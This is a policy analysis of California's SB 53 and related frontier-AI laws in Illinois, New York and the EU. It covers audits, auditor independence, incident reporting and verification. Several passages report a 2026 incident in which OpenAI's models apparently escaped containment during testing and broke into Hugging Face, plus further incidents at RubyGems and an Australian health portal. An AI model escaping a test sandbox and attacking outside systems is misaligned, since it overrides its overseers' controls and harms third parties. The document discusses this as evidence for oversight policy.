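If developers already do most of what SB 53 requires, its benefits have to come from what they don't already do. According to the California Senate press release, the act turns voluntary commitments into law to create a level playing field. In practice, it equalizes disclosure more than safety. If a careful developer spends two weeks testing a model and its rival spends two days, both can comply, but the rival has to summarize its testing. That helps the careful developer only if customers, investors or officials care about the difference.

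The requirement matters most for a company that would otherwise publish nothing, or only flattering results. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that voluntary reports vary so much that they can make some models look safer than others when only the reporting differs. SB 53 should reduce this problem by setting a minimum list of subjects that reports must cover, although companies still choose how much detail to give.

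The act also makes it harder for developers to drop a practice unnoticed, and it creates evidence for lawsuits. Transformer points out that published safety policies could help a court decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development. Suppose four of five large developers promise in their frameworks to test for a certain danger, and the fifth does not. If the fifth developer's model then helps someone commit a serious crime involving that danger, the victims could cite the other four's promises to argue that the developer was negligent.

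Nobody has measured how much these effects reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but one can work out how large the reduction would have to be. Suppose five large developers each spend $3 million a year on compliance and the state spends $2 million, for a total of $17 million. The table shows when the act would pay for itself, counting only property damage:

| Damage from one catastrophe | Reduction in annual risk needed |
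|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.7 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 0.17 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.017 percentage points, or about 1 in 5,900 |

Someone who thinks AI might cause billion-dollar accidents at worst could reasonably doubt that disclosure lowers the risk by 1.7 percentage points a year. Someone who takes a $100 billion disaster seriously needs to believe only that the act lowers the risk very slightly. Counting deaths would make the required reduction smaller still. Much of the disagreement over cost is therefore about how bad an AI catastrophe could be.

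False reassurance could change the result. If SB 53 delayed a much more effective law by even a year, the added risk during that year could easily outweigh every dollar in this calculation, making the act a bad bargain despite its low compliance costs.

### The case for a narrow law

The Reason Foundation defends SB 53 because of its limited scope. Researchers and companies don't yet agree on how to measure dangerous behavior in AI models, so a law that set technical standards now might set the wrong ones. A disclosure law leaves room for experiments and collects information that legislators can use to write better rules later. Dean Ball, a former White House AI advisor who had been a prominent critic of SB 1047, was also open to the bill. He told Transformer that he doubted mandatory disclosures would make the average American trust AI companies more, but that this "doesn't mean the bill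 isn't worth doing". If he is right, the disclosures are also less likely to give false reassurance, at least to voters.

The Reason Foundation attaches conditions to its support. It wants California to keep updating the definition of a frontier model, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. It says efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only an eighth as many in four years and would fall well below the threshold. Without updates to the definition, the law would become narrower every year.

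It also warns that reporting may become a box-checking exercise, especially the quarterly summaries of internal risk, which companies must file even when nothing has changed. A sentence confirming that nothing has changed takes little time to write. The more serious danger is that OES collects the summaries and does nothing with them. In that case the critics would be right about this part of the law, even if companies spent little on complying.

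The Reason Foundation's argument supports some ways of keeping a law narrow better than others. Covering only a few rich companies keeps costs away from startups, and leaving technical methods open avoids fixing them in law while the science is immature. But the argument also depends on the state learning from experience, and the narrow definition of a critical safety incident makes that harder. A short notice of each of the 2026 break-ins would have cost the companies almost nothing compared with investigating them and repairing the damage.

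## Comparing SB 53 with laws that add audits or minimum standards

By the end of 2026, legislators who wanted more than SB 53 had several examples to copy. Illinois had enacted an audit requirement, and the European Union had a risk standard backed by large fines. New York had passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases and then, it seems, dropped it. Three cases from 2026 help show what each of these provisions would fix: the risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards, the argument over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the break-in at Hugging Face.

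### The audit clause SB 53 lost

Until September 2025, SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its framework, and whether the framework was clear enough to determine that. An auditor who was negligent, or who knowingly misstated or left out something important, would have faced a fine of up to $10,000.

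The compliance check would have settled the dispute about the risk tiers, because an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could quickly find out whether it had assigned the tiers privately. The clarity check suits the Codex dispute, in which OpenAI called its own framework's wording ambiguous. An earlier audit might have caught the ambiguity and made OpenAI choose an interpretation before it had a product to launch.

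Neither check would necessarily have helped in the Hugging Face case. An auditor compares what a company did with what it promised, so an auditor would have counted the escape as a failure only if OpenAI had promised in its framework to contain models during tests.

The audit clause deleted from SB 53 would have started audits in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. That was late compared with the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits from 1 January 2026, according to Legiplex. Since no audits would have been due yet under the SB 53 clause, deleting it has not prevented any so far, and a new law could still require them before 2030.

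### Illinois: annual audits from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the state's House passed it unanimously, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The law closely follows SB 53 but adds a yearly audit of each large frontier developer. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

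Summaries of the Illinois law differ on what the auditor examines. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which suggests that the auditor judges how dangerous a model is. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute, which requires "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on frameworks. The auditor must describe how far the developer complied and make recommendations. The audit therefore checks whether the company kept its commitments, and a reader who relied on Crowell & Moring's description would expect too much from it.

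The audit should still cover much more than outsiders can see. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of its published documents. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, the procedures that make employees do what the company promised. For example, if a company can launch a model without anyone confirming that the safety tests are complete, an auditor could report that weakness before a team skips a test.

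The public will see much less, because the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30 days. Developers' summaries of their own framework revisions already leave out or blur many of the changes, and a company could be just as selective about an audit. Legislators could reduce that risk by having the auditor write the summary.

Illinois's audits also partly make up for California's lack of them. Mondaq interprets the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are available to their residents, so all three apply to the same large companies. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework, released the day the Illinois House voted, to meet all three states' requirements. If OpenAI is still using that framework in 2028 and hasn't assigned the tiers, its Illinois auditor should find out. California's Attorney General could then read the published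 summary and subpoena the full report.

### What New York gave up

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines ran up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The ban, which has no equivalent in SB 53, would have applied even to a developer that had followed its own framework perfectly.

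Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the 2026 amendments rewrote it along the lines of SB 53. They appear to have removed the ban. Mondaq lists New York's duties as transparency reports, frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections, with no limit on releases. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) contradicts part of that list, reporting that New York has no whistleblower provisions. Confirming that the ban is gone would require checking the amended statute.

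The ban would have been hard to enforce because a court would have had to decide what risk is unreasonable for a technology whose risks experts can't yet measure well. Courts do decide whether conduct was reasonable in negligence cases, but usually after an injury, when they know what went wrong.

New York kept one advantage over California. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that RAISE combines incident reporting with an oversight office. That office could compare companies' documents and notice a missing section without waiting for a complaint, though it can't confirm a private test result without access to the company's records. New York doesn't require independent audits either.

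### California's auditors without mandatory audits

The two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 set up a system for auditing AI but do not clearly require developers to be audited. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations that can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The governor's description of the laws, published in Random Lengths News, includes no requirement that frontier developers hire an auditor, although news coverage described the laws as requiring audits.

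The recommendations that Newsom released two months later also suggest that state law does not already require independent testing, since they would "require companies to undergo independent safety testing and verification". Assessment is voluntary for now, so a careless developer can decline it. A voluntary assessment is still informative, perhaps more so than a compulsory framework, because outsiders can ask why a company refused.

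The November recommendations in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* go much further than SB 53. The state would set baseline safety standards, and licensed verifiers would turn them into test procedures and assess models throughout development. According to UA.News, the verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement and order a shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it in court.

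A shutdown power would have done little to limit the attack on Hugging Face, which had stopped it before OpenAI traced it to OpenAI's own models. The state can't order a company to shut down a model that nobody has identified. A containment standard with regular outside tests would have had a better chance of preventing the attack, because a verifier might have found the escape route before the models used it.

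### Europe's standard and its gaps

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the three state laws, so the Act covers more models. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

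Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories promise to set criteria for acceptable risk and to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks meet those criteria. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a company searches for qualified ones but finds none.

This is a loose adequacy standard, because the company still writes the criteria, and it may achieve little. In xAI's June 2026 framework, for example, the test for acceptable risk uses the EU's vocabulary and closely follows the code's approach, but it is still loosely worded.

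European regulators have more power to reject such a document. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue, while SB 53's maximum fine equals about 26 minutes' revenue.

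But a large fine doesn't help if the law doesn't cover the event. *Pacing Frontier AI Models* summarizes Huijts as saying that the AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market. The attack on Hugging Face came from this kind of testing. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two more incidents, at the software repository RubyGems in May 2026 and at an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI didn't report the first and hasn't said whether it reported the second to the EU's AI Office. The institute thinks uncertainty about the reporting duty may be part of the reason. Like California's, Europe's incident reporting rules depend on a definition that companies can read narrowly.

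The EU also publishes less, because the safety documents regulators receive under its code may never be made public in full. SB 53 does require publication, but officials have few means of checking the documents. A legislature could reasonably want both public documents and officials able to check them.

| Law | Limits training or release? | Sets an adequacy standard? | Requires verification? | Penalizes breaches meaningfully? | Reaches internal use? |
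|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if a developer's own framework does | No | No | Rarely; $1 million at most per violation | Yes, through frameworks and confidential summaries |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Untested; no private lawsuits under the act | Yes, through frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Apparently not | Apparently not | No | Rarely; $3 million at most for a repeat violation | Probably, on SB 53's model |
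| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | For auditors, not for models | Apparently voluntary | Not for declining an audit | If the developer agrees |
| EU AI Act and code | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, in general terms | Partly, under the code | Yes, up to 3% of turnover | Mostly not |
| California's November 2026 proposals (not law) | Yes, through caps and emergency shutdowns | Yes | Yes | Depends on the bill | Yes |

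The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three state laws together move American regulation toward the EU's model. They do in the subjects they cover, but none of the three clearly sets a standard of acceptable risk, and California's and New York's fines are much lower than the EU's.

### What a passed audit proves

An honest, competent audit can still leave people with the wrong impression. Imagine ten developers, five with strong frameworks and five with weak ones. The weak frameworks ask for so little that all five companies comply. The strong ones are harder to follow, and one of the five companies misses a promised test. (All these numbers are invented.)

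| Check | Strong frameworks that pass | Weak frameworks that pass | Share of passes with a strong framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Compliance | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Compliance and clarity | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Compliance, clarity and a minimum standard | 4 | 0 | 100% |

If a law requires compliance audits but sets no minimum standards, passing an audit is slight evidence that a company's framework is weaker, because only companies that promised a lot fail. After a failure, the company's lawyers may advise it to promise less the next year.

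The clarity check from SB 53's deleted clause helps with four of the five weak frameworks in this example because they are too vague to audit. The fifth is clear and the company follows it exactly, but it commits the company only to running one benchmark and sending an email about the result, so only a minimum standard can rule it out.

Illinois requires the compliance check. An auditor who couldn't tell whether a company had kept a vague promise could say so in the recommendations, which would partly serve as a clarity check. But the company doesn't have to rewrite the promise unless the law also requires it to act on the recommendations.

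So an audit can fail to remove the false reassurance, because people who used to trust a company for having a framework may now trust it for passing the audit. Someone who also reads the framework is in a much better position, since a demanding framework and a clean audit together are good evidence of careful practice. The published summary could help everyone else by listing the main promises beside the results. Very few people would be reassured to read that a company had promised to run one benchmark and had run it.

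### Who chooses the auditor

All of this assumes the auditor is honest. In Illinois, the developer hires and pays its own auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor can't have any other financial interest in the developer and that the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year.

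If the contract is worth $5 million a year and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 10 percentage points, writing an honest but harsh report costs the auditor $500,000 on average. SB 53's deleted clause capped the fine for a bad audit at $10,000, which would hardly have changed that incentive. Auditors also have a reputation to protect, because nobody will value the approval of a firm that approves everyone. That restrains them best when outsiders can discover their mistakes, which is difficult when the evidence is confidential.

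Auditors can face pressure from AI companies even when the companies don't pay them. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. METR says it takes no money from those companies, but it still needs them to give it access, so banning payments would not remove the pressure.

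*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, makes a cruder charge about outside evaluators. It claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. If that figure is right, Accenture would have $200 million a year to lose, which is a lot for an evaluator. The piece also notes that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Neither point shows that anyone has softened a finding, and METR's published account of the Hugging Face attack was unflattering to OpenAI.

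The usual remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Newsom's panel recommended that California license auditors, revoke the license of any that lack independence or expertise, and consider having state officials assign the evaluations. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a similar federal system, in which the government would do most of the examining itself. The government would also accredit private verifiers, eventually assign one to each area of risk, and send one in when it suspected a problem. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI proposes letting private firms take over gradually as the market matures, while the government keeps the power to step in when they fail.

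There is good evidence from another industry for assigning auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment that assigned auditors to some of the plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

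The experiment changed several things at once, so assignment may not explain the whole effect. An AI company's safeguards are also harder to recheck than a chimney's smoke, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a safeguard is strong enough. Assignment would work best for checking facts such as whether a test took place, and compliance audits mostly cover facts of this kind.

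It also requires enough auditors to assign. Few people outside the companies can test a frontier model well, and many of them may hope to work for a developer one day. A waiting period before auditors could join a company they had audited would help, but it would also make the job less attractive.

### Standards and approval before release

Audits slow a company down only if they include a requirement it can fail. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues for compulsory vetting to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release. This would answer more of the racing objection than any audit of a company's own framework, because an official could block the release. It would still not restrict training or internal use unless the vetting began earlier.

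Dean Ball, the former White House advisor, opposes this kind of licensing. His *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on that body. He would rather have private organizations verify companies' safety claims. His worry about political pressure is fair, and it also applies to California's proposed shutdown power. But private verifiers face commercial pressure, and unless someone else sets the standard, they can only check the claims a company chooses to make.

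A legislature could set minimum standards without requiring approval of every model. It could require each developer to keep test records, have outsiders attack its containment systems once a year, and name an executive who can stop a release. An auditor could check all three. These rules wouldn't show that a model is safe, but they would rule out a framework that consists only of one benchmark and an email.

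### Carnegie and AEI on what should come next

Two think tanks reviewed the state laws in the autumn of 2026, and both defend starting with disclosure. In *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November, Singer and colleagues write that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later policies.

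They also write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". This is generous to SB 53, which leaves most verification for later, and no official routinely checks those claims now. Before Illinois acted, the law firm Akerman wrote that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their frameworks.

Singer and colleagues partly concede this in their recommendations. They write that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, and that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They also list the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices that will shape the law for years. More detail would make an audit more useful, since an auditor can hardly check whether a company has kept a promise to take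 appropriate steps.

The report discloses that several contributors have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the California Report behind SB 53, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Ball, who was on the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen has moved to OES, which receives the incident reports. The report states that they finished their work on it before moving, and advice to strengthen verification does not obviously favor a developer. Still, the people who design the rules, work for the companies and run the state's program come from one small group, which also makes independent auditors hard to find.

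John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) was published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors lighter regulation. Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". His point about the pace of change, like the Reason Foundation's case for a narrow law, is a strong argument against writing particular tests or danger thresholds into a statute.

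Changing technology is a much weaker argument against audits than against minimum standards. An auditor who checks whether a company kept its promises can use the latest version of the company's framework each year, so the law doesn't have to change whenever the technology does.
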